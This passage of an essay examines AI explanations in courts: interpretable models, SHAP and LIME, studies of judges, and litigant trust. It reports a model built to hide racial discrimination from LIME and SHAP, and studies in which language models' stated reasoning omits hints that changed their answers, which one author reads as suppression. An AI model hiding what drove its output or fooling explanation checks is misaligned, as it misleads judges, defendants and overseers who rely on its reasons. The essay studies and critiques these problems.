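Criminal records need that sort of correction. Garrett and Rudin cite a review by Virginia's sentencing commission that found the type of drug missing in 49% of drug cases and the defendant's race missing in 35% of all cases. Longer forms also create more opportunities for error. If a clerk mistypes 1% of entries, independently of one another, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with 9% for a form with nine entries, as in the PSA.

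### Should courts allow only interpretable models?

Rudin proposed that nobody should be allowed to use a black box for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Garrett and Rudin turn the idea into a legal presumption that any AI used in criminal cases should be fully understandable to judges, lawyers and jurors. The government would need strong evidence to justify an exception. They do not assume that courts should use AI at all. Garrett extends the argument to other decisions that take away liberty or property, because a person has no meaningful notice if nobody can say which factors counted (Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026)).

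The presumption seems better than the flat rule. Under the "equally well" standard, a vendor could avoid the rule by finding a test on which its product performs slightly better. Under a presumption, the government would also have to argue that the gain is worth the loss of understanding. The accuracy reports in the weaker proposal would be useful in either case, since without them a judge cannot know what the black box adds.

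A black box can be slightly more accurate than a simpler model. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black box with an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input. The black box ranked a random case with the outcome above a random case without it 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the additive model, a difference of 17 correct rankings in every 1,000 pairs. The paper concludes that an accurate black box with separate explanations is a good combination. That may be true for a bank, but a prisoner might reasonably prefer the additive model because he can check it.

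Other recent work on tabular data suggests that the performance gap between interpretable models and black boxes is small and depends on the problem. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that matched standard black boxes on two datasets and performed slightly worse than the best one on another. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models compete well on small tables but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs in combination. The invented system in the last section is a small example of inputs combining in this way. A person can easily read a rule about two interacting inputs, but probably not one about thirty.

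An agency also can't choose the best type of readable model in advance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes/no outcomes, no method was reliably the best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not predict which method would do best. Someone therefore has to try several, and the methods that search for very short models take longer to train.

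### Images, DNA and language

The argument from noise is much weaker outside tables of personal data. Rudin accepts that enormously complex networks dominate image recognition and language. Rudin's explanation is that a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a complex model has a right answer to find. The question of whether the man on a security camera is the defendant also has a right answer.

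In *Interpretable algorithmic forensics*, Garrett and Rudin (2023) nevertheless extend their case to face recognition and DNA mixtures. One of their image examples in the later article is a bird classifier that was as accurate as its black-box rivals and could show that the red cap led it to choose "red-bellied woodpecker". This shows that a readable image model is possible, but it is weak evidence about faces, whose differences are harder for people to name.

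Data from a degraded DNA sample are noisy, but a program such as STRmix needs a very long calculation to separate the contributors to a mixture. Its developers can publish and justify every step, and a defence expert could test them. No juror will follow the whole calculation, however, so the program does not meet the standard that the points table meets. A two-input formula for predicting reoffending does not show whether a simpler program could separate DNA mixtures.

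Large language models have no equally capable interpretable substitute; a points table, for example, cannot summarise a witness statement. A 2024 letter from Garrett, Rudin and others focused on predictive uses of AI, "not on large language models" (Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Input Regarding AI and Criminal Justice* (2024)). If a court allowed only interpretable models, the alternative to a machine summary would be a clerk who reads the file, so the court would have to compare the machine with the clerk. The presumption in favour of interpretable models still applies if someone asks a chatbot to estimate a defendant's risk, because interpretable models are available for that task.

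### Can a lay person use a simple model?

Researchers often call a model interpretable because they can read it themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Across four experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. All participants saw the same apartments, and the main groups saw the same predictions. The researchers varied whether the model used two inputs or eight, and whether participants could see the formula.

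People who saw the two-input formula were the best at working out what the model would predict, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-input black box. One apartment was unusual, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

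This was probably because the formula took up their attention. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual. Participants who could see the formula also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they had made their own estimate first. A visible formula with eight inputs produced some of the worst results, which is slightly worrying for the PSA because it uses nine factors.

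The participants were pricing apartments, so the results may not carry over to a courtroom. A short, visible formula helped them reproduce the calculation, which a defendant has to do to check his score. But it also made it harder for them to notice when the formula did not suit a case, which a judge has to do. A defendant may be better than these participants at spotting what is odd about his own case, since he knows it and has every reason to look. To help the judge, a court could copy the researchers' note and flag unusual records on the assessment.

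### What a readable formula leaves out

A person can understand every line of a model and still not know what its designers chose to predict, which data they used, or how much risk they thought was enough. The rule list above predicts arrests, which are only a stand-in for crimes. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies this problem with felony cases from a large American county, and it simulates actual offending because nobody can observe it directly. Holsinger and colleagues quote Dressel and Farid as saying that black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. That ratio need not match the difference in drug use, but a model trained on arrests will still learn it.

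The choice of outcome can also change what counts as a good model. In the Broward County data, 48% of defendants were arrested again for something, but only 11% for violence. A one-line model that predicts no arrest for violence for every defendant is therefore right 89% of the time. Judged by accuracy alone, this fully readable model is as good as COMPAS.

The 65% figure for COMPAS also depends on a threshold, because researchers chose to count a medium score as a prediction of reoffending. The threshold in CORELS is harder to see. Its formula counts every mistake equally, so it predicts an arrest for a group whenever more than half of the group's members in the data were arrested. That treats locking up a harmless person as being as bad as releasing someone who is arrested later, and a legal system in which liberty is the norm would presumably require a higher threshold. A 19-year-old man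 with no record can see in seconds why the list predicts his arrest. But to argue that the prediction should not keep him in jail, he would need to know whether 51% or 90% of the young men in his group were arrested, which the list does not show.

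## Do explanations report what the system actually did?

A language model can produce a convincing reason for a defendant's score even if that reason had nothing to do with the score. An explanation is *plausible* if it makes sense to the reader, and *faithful* to the degree that it matches what actually produced the output. Anyone can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but judging faithfulness requires testing the system.

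The defendant described earlier had a "pending charge" that was really a warrant nobody had served on him. "He has missed court before, so he may well do it again" is a plausible explanation of his high-risk label, and his lawyer might spend the whole hearing answering it instead of challenging the warrant. A plausible explanation can leave him worse off than no explanation, because without one his lawyer might have checked every entry.

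Human judges may also give reasons other than the ones that moved them, and the law mostly tolerates this. But a judge's decision rests on the written reasons, and an appeal court can set it aside if they are legally flawed, whatever the judge was thinking. A court, by contrast, relies on a risk score only because the system is supposed to be reliable, so people who receive a false account of the system cannot check that reliability. Faithful explanations matter less when a judge treats a machine-written paragraph purely as an argument and checks its facts and law herself.

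### Whoever picks the reference picks the story

As the worked example showed, SHAP's answer depends on the reference person. Here are three accounts of the same risk of 0.60:

| Reference person has | Reference person's risk | Share of missed court date | Share of pending charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Pending charge only | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Missed court date only | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

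The arithmetic is correct in every row. An agency that wants to avoid discussing the unserved warrant can use the second row and truthfully report that the pending charge contributed nothing. The defence would prefer the third row, where the charge accounts for the entire difference from the reference person.

The zero in the second row means only that the defendant and the reference person both have a pending charge, so the charge cannot explain a difference between them. A reader who doesn't know which reference was used will probably think the charge did not matter. Each row answers its own question faithfully, but is misleading when read as an answer to the question the defendant likely has in mind.

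In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) calculated SHAP values twice for one person in an invented population of two groups. They used the person's own group as the reference the first time and the whole population the second. Changing the reference moved almost all the credit for the output from one input to the other.

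### Methods that disagree

The choice of method matters as well as the choice of reference. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to reproduce the high and low COMPAS labels of 4,937 defendants from seven facts about each. They then explained its outputs with six methods, including LIME and SHAP. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the seven facts in broadly opposite orders for some defendants.

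The explanation methods agreed less on text. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top words. Court files are much longer than the sentences in that test, so there is little reason to expect the methods to agree more on them.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. But they expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

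The researchers also showed conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network to people who work with such methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. An expert witness asked to justify using SHAP may likewise have no better reason than that she usually uses it.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. An expert witness would then have fewer conflicting explanations to defend in cross-examination. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement wouldn't show that the explanations were faithful to what the system did.

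### A racist model with innocent explanations

Besides choosing a convenient explanation method, a dishonest developer can disguise the model itself. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues used the COMPAS data to build a model that used only race, labelling every African-American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. When they disguised it in the simplest way, LIME ranked an irrelevant, made-up input first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP ranked something other than race first for 84% of them. A version with two made-up inputs fooled SHAP less often, in 67% of cases.

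On the real defendants' records, the model built to fool LIME made the same decision as the openly racist model every time, and the model built to fool SHAP did so 91% of the time. Anyone who ignored the explanations and compared the results for black and white defendants would have seen the discrimination.

Slack and colleagues showed that this kind of deception is possible, not that any vendor practises it. Researchers have since proposed defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025). In the original experiments, the disguise built for LIME did not work against SHAP, so the other side's expert could make deception harder by not telling the developer in advance which method they will use.

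### Explanations between opponents

Bordt and colleagues think the problem is not limited to deliberate fraud. They distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Developers debugging their own model are in a cooperative setting and want the most informative explanation they can get. In an adversarial setting, such as a refused loan, the bank wants an explanation that the customer cannot use against it, and under most proposals the bank supplies the explanation.

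The bank can influence the explanation without cheating, because it can legitimately choose the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and the reference data. On a set of diabetes data, Bordt and colleagues trained two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions, and still found a patient for whom both models made the same prediction with different SHAP explanations. On German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant, so the bank can give the applicant the one most favorable to itself.

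The applicant can't easily object to the bank's choice of explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output, so there is no standard for judging that choice. An outside examiner can reject absurd explanations but can't show that one reasonable explanation is more correct than another. She can't even check that an explanation has any connection with the model unless she can submit inputs and see the results. They say that once she can do that, she should ignore the explanation and test the model directly.

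This argument is persuasive about feature attributions. No pair of numbers can express the four risk figures in the worked example, so no attribution is uniquely right. The argument is weaker against counterfactuals, because a claim like "Without the pending charge, he would not have been labelled high risk" is either true or false of the system, and anyone with access can check it. The danger is that the agency can select which counterfactuals to report, and a court could reduce it by letting the defendant name the change. If his lawyer asks for the score without the unserved warrant, the agency can't choose a different counterfactual to report instead.

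The last step of the argument also depends on who produces the explanation. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may look much like existing explanation methods, but they care that she designs and runs the tests herself. A defence expert who runs LIME on the system is therefore in a much better position than a defendant who receives LIME's output from the prosecution.

### Passages from human rights cases

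With legal documents, a lawyer can at least compare an explanation with the reasons a lawyer would give. Namazov and colleagues did this for the two methods described earlier, MaRC and ISR, which mark the passages behind a prediction that the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. They used ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. One legal expert selected the important passages from the facts by hand. A second expert then read only the selected passages, 30 sets in all, and judged whether the passages in each set together supported the finding of a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that there had been one.

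ISR's passages failed on both questions in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. The first expert chose fewer, longer passages, which kept the order of events intact. The machine-selected passages often broke off mid-sentence, just before the important fact.

Namazov and colleagues also measured faithfulness, using the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests from the worked example, rescaled so that a higher score is better on both:

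| Passages chosen by | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Random scoring | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 |

They call these scores strong, which is accurate for MaRC but overstates the result for ISR, whose sufficiency score is barely better than chance. In a third test, they removed the marked words and retrained the model. ISR ranked above MaRC in that test, though neither ranked first, so the measures of faithfulness also give conflicting results.

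The title *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* refers to experts disagreeing with the methods, not with each other. Only one person judged the final 30 sets, so there is no agreement figure for them. In a training round on five other cases, several experts judged individual passages, and their agreement was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. By majority vote, they found that only 21 of 329 passages supported the outcome. The study was small, with ten cases and one evaluator, but the result was one-sided.

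An expert who finds a passage baffling has shown only that it is implausible, not that the method that selected it is bad. If MaRC's scores are right, its passages did drive much of the prediction, and the classifier was relying on scraps of text that no lawyer would consider a reason. That would be a useful finding about the classifier, similar to the finding, made with LIME, that a classifier of online posts relied on the word "Posting".

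Santosh, Ashley and colleagues (2024), in their survey of legal AI, *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP*, explain that such results are likely because most recent systems predict the legal conclusion directly from the text, without explicit legal reasoning. A faithful account of such a system cannot give a legal reason for its prediction, because the system did not use one.

### High marks for good writing

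Lawyers rate generated explanations much more highly. In the study by Nair and Anish, three advocates rated 25 explanations from each of four language models. The best model averaged 4.57 out of 5 for clarity, 4.37 for usefulness and 4.96 for how well its explanations connected the facts to the predicted outcome.

The last score is almost perfect, yet the same model's predictions were wrong in nearly a fifth of cases. If the 25 rated explanations were typical, four or five of them justified the wrong result. The model wrote each explanation to fit the outcome it had predicted, and a competent writer can do this for almost any outcome. Explanations of wrong results could still score well because the advocates were judging whether the outcome followed from the explanation.

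Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues (2025), in *NyayaRAG*, used automatic measures instead, including similarity to reference texts and scores from another language model. They say their system can produce "legally faithful explanations", meaning explanations that follow the way courts reason, which is different from accurately reporting how the system reached its prediction. When their model received only the facts of a case, it predicted the outcome correctly a little over half the time, but it still had to justify every prediction. A litigant reading one of these justifications could not tell from it that the model was wrong almost half the time.

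Such ratings help determine whether a lawyer would want the tool as a drafting aid, but they cannot show why the system made its prediction. A high rating may even make the reason harder to find, because people are less likely to investigate an explanation that reads well.

### Do a language model's reasons mention what influenced it?

Researchers can test whether a language model's stated reasons include what actually influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer B. If the answer changes to B, the hint presumably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

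*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises earlier tests of whether models' stated reasoning reports what influenced their answers. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that hints systematically changed models' answers without appearing in their step-by-step reasoning. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average, so length is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

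Young then tested 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The worst model mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 39.7% of its cases and the best in 89.9%, and the rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. The best result is much better than the figures from 2025, but that model still failed to mention about one in ten of the hints that changed its answer, in a test where the experimenter knew exactly what to look for.

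How often the reasoning mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. Hints about what the user believed were mentioned in only 53.9% of the relevant cases. This should worry courts because legal requests often contain such hints. A judge might write that she is inclined to dismiss an appeal, then ask for an analysis of the arguments. If the model's answer supports dismissal, its stated reasons may cover only the case law, and she will think she has a second opinion.

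A litigant who receives only the final answer may also see less than the researchers did. Young's keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young infers that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are shorter and leave most things out. In either case, the litigant will usually not learn about the influence.

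All these percentages depend on what researchers count as a mention. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested whether asking models to be open would solve the problem. The experiment, run in December 2025, gave 11 leading models hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Under ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 20.7% of trials. This figure includes trials in which the hint had no effect, so it is not comparable with those above. Warning the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

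An explicit order to report any hints raised the reporting rate to 100%, but it also made the models less accurate and more likely to follow misleading hints. They also reported hints in 68.2% of trials where there were none. That figure may be too high, because Mehta counted mentions by searching for words such as "hint", so a correct statement that the question contained no hints could have counted as a false report.

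Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and 99.4% of the replies were yes. He takes this as evidence that the models had seen the hint and left it out. But the question was leading, and the models could reread the hint in the conversation before replying, so their replies do not establish what influenced the original answers.

These experiments use artificial hints, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for other signs of the problem, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying each with different reasoning. In its tests, models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

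*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint tests are too strict, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any short account leaves things out, but what it includes may still be accurate. Other work, mentioned earlier, found that a model's explanations help predict what it will do next. This is a reasonable defence of explanations as evidence, but it helps a litigant only when the explanation mentions a suspect factor. A defendant's lawyer has something to investigate if the stated reasoning refers to his ethnicity, but she learns very little if it does not, because the explanation may have left that influence out.

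### Testing the system instead

A court that still wants to use a post-hoc explanation can ask for a fidelity test, which measures how closely the explanation reproduces the system's outputs. A large gap would be a good reason to reject the explanation, but the gap between LIME's rule and the invented system is small. The test is most useful for excluding poor explanations. It cannot settle a dispute about the reference person, because all three SHAP accounts reproduce the defendant's score exactly.

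An audit tests the system itself. An examiner who is allowed to submit inputs can change one entry in a defendant's record, or run a large set of real records and compare the results by race. The second test would have exposed the model that fooled LIME. An expert can test a language model in the same way, by submitting the judge's request several times with the remark about dismissing the appeal and several times without it, then comparing the answers. The hint experiments use this method to find out whether a hint had an effect, and it does not require anyone to trust the model's own account.

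If the examiner also gets the source code and training data, she can retrain the system and see how much its results depend on the developer's choices. Bordt and colleagues warn that she may still struggle to prove that any particular choice was wrong, and that few examiners have the resources for this work. A defendant with a court-appointed lawyer certainly lacks them, so a right to have the system rerun with a few chosen changes to the input may be more useful to him than a right to inspect the whole system.

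The remaining option is an interpretable model. Bordt and colleagues expect that most of their criticism doesn't apply to such models, although they want more research to confirm this. Someone could still produce a misleading SHAP explanation of the PSA by choosing a convenient reference person, but the defendant could ignore it and read the points table.

SMILE + IBP, a 2009 system described by Santosh and colleagues, is a partial equivalent for legal text. One program identifies legally relevant factors in a case, such as whether the owner of a trade secret took measures to protect it. An explicit model of the legal issues then predicts the outcome from those factors. Building such a model takes a lot of expensive legal expertise, and the program that finds the factors can be a black box. But each factor is a statement about the case, so a lawyer who thinks the program got one wrong can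 point to the page in the file that contradicts it.

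## How do judges and litigants respond to explanations?

An accurate explanation does not help a defendant if the judge misreads or ignores it. Researchers have seldom tested explanations on sitting judges, and the best-documented attempt did not go as they had hoped.

### Eight judges and a hypothetical defendant

Yacoby and colleagues showed eight state judges the counterfactual explanations they had made for the PSA. Four of the judges were from a Mountain state and four from the Southwest. All eight worked in districts that use the PSA, and they had been judges for an average of 16 years. In video calls of about an hour, the judges thought aloud while deciding invented cases modelled on real ones from Iowa.

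For each case, the judge read the charge, the defendant's record and the PSA's recommendation, which ran from A (least restrictive) to F, and decided whether and how to release the defendant. Two boxes then appeared. One listed single changes to the record that would have led to a milder recommendation, and the other listed changes that would have led to a stricter one. The researchers asked whether the judge wanted to revise the decision.

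The boxes were meant to show judges how much a small change in a defendant's record could alter the tool's recommendation. If one more missed hearing would move a defendant from monthly phone calls to electronic monitoring, a judge might trust the recommendation less or look more closely at the hearings the defendant had missed.

The judges took the hypothetical changes for facts. One saw a counterfactual with one missed hearing instead of two and thought the defendant's record now showed only one. Others wanted to know what offense the "pending charge" in the box was for, although no such charge existed and the tool would have treated any charge the same way. The judges were also puzzled that the same man's record seemed to have become both better and worse, and one said, "I'm at an impasse."

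Once the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges lost interest in them. "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" one asked. The researchers wondered whether their instructions had caused this, so they gave the second group of four a live presentation on what counterfactuals are and how a judge might use them. Nearly all of that group could explain the idea correctly, but they didn't use it either.

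Yacoby and colleagues suspect legal training is the cause. Lawyers routinely use counterfactuals about what somebody did on the occasion in dispute. In a negligence case, for example, a court asks whether the victim would still have been hurt if the driver had been careful. The boxes instead changed a defendant's past record to show how the tool works, and the judges thought their job was to decide about the actual defendant.

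The judges had a point, because these were paper cases without lawyers and nobody suggested that an entry in the record might be wrong. A counterfactual is most useful when an entry is doubtful, like the unserved warrant in the earlier example. One of the eight judges could imagine a similar use, treating a sensitive factor as a prompt for questions at a hearing, where the lawyers might explain an old missed court date. Counterfactuals may therefore be most useful to a judge when a defence lawyer presents the result as an ordinary argument about the facts.

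The misreading is more worrying than the lack of interest. A judge who detains a man because of a conviction in one of the boxes is relying on something that never happened, which Yacoby and colleagues think would probably violate the man's right to due process. All eight judges made this mistake, though eight is too few to say how common it would be.

### How much the score matters to judges

An explanation of a score can affect a decision only if the score does. Most of the eight judges said they paid more attention to the charge and the record than to the score, and one claimed never to look at the recommendations in court. But two who said they relied mainly on the facts also described deferring to the tool, one when the recommendation was at either extreme and the other for consistency. Another judge reported being asked to follow the recommendations so that researchers could evaluate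 the tool.

Court data are a better guide to how judges behave than judges' own accounts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges and risk assessment tools, including the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. In the trial, judges who received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) followed them 70% of the time, but they misjudged who would reoffend no less often than judges deciding without the PSA. The 70% figure overstates the tool's influence, because judges would have made many of the same decisions anyway. In Virginia, the effect of a sentencing tool's recommendations shrank over time.

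Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that judges rely too much on such tools. If this is right, a court that adds explanations to stop judges from blindly obeying a score is addressing a problem that American judges don't seem to have. Helping judges disagree with the score for good reasons is harder. In one study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm's recommendations. They were less likely than other judges to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. A plain list of what the tool had and had not considered might help a judge more than a counterfactual would, because it would show her which facts she still had to weigh.

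Judges who already ignore most of a case file may well ignore an added explanation too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment on bail in which a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

These findings concern numerical scores, and the review excludes tools that summarise or draft documents. A judge may find a language model's analysis of an appeal harder to disregard than a score, because the analysis is written as a legal argument.

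### Do explanations help people catch wrong advice?

A useful explanation should make people more willing to follow good advice and less willing to follow bad. An explanation that makes them more willing to follow both is only persuasive. Recent experiments measuring this have mostly used lay people, and few of the tasks involved law.

The experiment closest to a courtroom setting is a parole study by Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. In it, 48 Americans without special expertise decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The recommendations were simulated and right exactly half the time, so they contained no useful information.

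A participant who ignored the advice would have agreed with it about 50% of the time. Participants actually agreed with it 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy stayed close to 60%. The participants therefore gave some weight to worthless advice, and a warning about bias did little to change that.

The paper's title refers to a different result, a narrowing of the gap between each participant's accuracy on black and on white candidates. The gap averaged 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 with the AI's advice, and 11.1 with both the advice and the chart. But participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and the researchers measured the size of the gap regardless of direction. Chance alone produces such gaps, and they are larger when there are fewer cases. An unbiased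 person who is right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation showed no significant problem with the unequal numbers of cases, but those numbers could account for the whole improvement, so the experiment is weak evidence that the chart made anyone fairer.

More encouraging results come from questions taken from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten logic questions each, along with an AI's answers, of which six were right and four wrong. Each group of 20 saw something different beside the answer:

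| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. People who read them were more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time, but they still failed to correct more than half of its wrong answers.

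The same team found no such benefit on visual puzzles, where people work out the missing panel in a pattern. Those who read a language model's explanation corrected only 16.2% of its wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. In a separate test with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made people more confident. One of the judges in the PSA study reacted similarly to the counterfactuals, becoming "even more firmly convinced I was right".

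A likely reason for the contrast is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the explanation, so a careful reader can see when a step in the argument doesn't follow. A judge who has read the file and looks up the cases can check a draft legal analysis in much the same way. She can't check a risk score like this, because nothing in the file establishes whether the defendant will come to court. The LSAT result is therefore more encouraging for AI-written legal argument than for explanations of risk scores.

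Studies outside law are less favourable. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but the share of wrong advice that they overrode was effectively unchanged, at 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which people screened ideas with a language model's help. Explanations made them especially likely to follow its advice to reject an idea, even when that advice was wrong. If judges reacted the same way to advice against release, they would be more likely to detain defendants who should have been released.

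Highlighting important passages seems to have little effect. In a pilot by Branting and colleagues, highlighted text did not improve people's predictions of case outcomes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested highlighting on people who were assessing tutoring, and found no notable effect on how often they followed the AI into error. When the AI gave only a label, experienced tutors followed it into error 66% of the time and members of the public 75.5%. When the label came with written reasoning alone, the two groups did not differ significantly. This gives a small reason to doubt that judicial experience protects against a well-written mistake.

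People may also choose not to look at an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as lenders, with access to an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Judges don't receive bonuses, but a judge who fears criticism for releasing the wrong person might have a similar reason not to ask how a risk score was calculated. A court could remove that choice by printing the explanation on the same page as the score.

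### Trust and the decision to appeal

Litigants, unlike judges, receive the decision and have to choose whether to accept it. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case decided with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation in the case, and the rest received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the results on seven-point scales.

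On a scale with a midpoint of 4, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. These changes are substantial, but people with an explanation were only roughly neutral about the reliability of the process and still leaned slightly towards an appeal.

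A general account of how the AI works lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, and a specific account of how it reached its recommendation lowered it by 0.93. These figures are surprisingly close, because only the specific account could help a person judge whether to appeal. The general account would be the same for someone with a strong case and someone with a hopeless one. Most of the effect apparently did not depend on learning anything about one's own case.

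Fewer appeals are a good thing only if the decisions were right. An explanation that discourages a hopeless appeal saves the litigant money and disappointment, but if it discourages a man whose record wrongly includes someone else's missed hearing, it keeps him in jail. The press release describes no comparison between sound and faulty decisions, so its figures cannot distinguish these effects. A better test would give half the participants a decision with a mistake they could find, such as a wrong date, and see whether explanations reduced appeals only among the other half.

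The participants also had nothing at stake. Someone who has lost custody of a child or spent a month in jail may read an explanation much more suspiciously, or may be too exhausted to read it at all. Little is known about such people. The Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* (July 2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system affected the people whose cases went through them.

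Human review has a similarly reassuring effect. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to evaluate decisions on bail, sentencing and arbitration. Participants thought decisions by an algorithm alone were less fair than decisions by a human. This gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final word, even if the review was minimal. Among black liberals, the gap only narrowed. The researchers warn of "human-washing", where a token review can make a flawed process look legitimate.

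A court could therefore do a good deal to win acceptance for its AI system by issuing a general leaflet and having a judge glance at each recommendation, even though neither step would correct any mistakes. This is a good reason not to treat surveys of trust as evidence that a system works.

### The case against explanations

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, argue that this danger is built into the idea of explaining AI to the people it affects. They start from the reasons why the law makes human decision-makers explain themselves, and find four:

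- It improves the decision, because someone who has to write down reasons thinks more slowly and carefully.
- It supports due process, because the losing side needs to know the reasons in order to challenge them.
- It respects both the person affected and the decision-maker as people who act for reasons.
- It strengthens the decision-maker's authority, because people accept a decision more readily when they know the grounds for it.

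They then ask which of these an explanation of an AI output can achieve. It cannot improve the decision, because an algorithm doesn't become more careful when somebody will explain its output later. It does little for due process, because methods such as SHAP give an expert only a clue to investigate, which a lay person may not understand. They also share Bordt and colleagues' worry about explanations between opposing parties, and doubt that a machine can show respect for anyone.

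That leaves authority, where Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think AI explanations may do better than human ones. Language models can write convincing reasons for wrong answers and adapt them to the reader. The researchers cite evidence that people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. They also cite a 2017 survey of research on explanations, which found growing interest in raising users' trust and persuading them, while work on showing how systems operate had levelled off or declined. They conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good if an explanation increases a decision's authority without making the decision better or easier to challenge.

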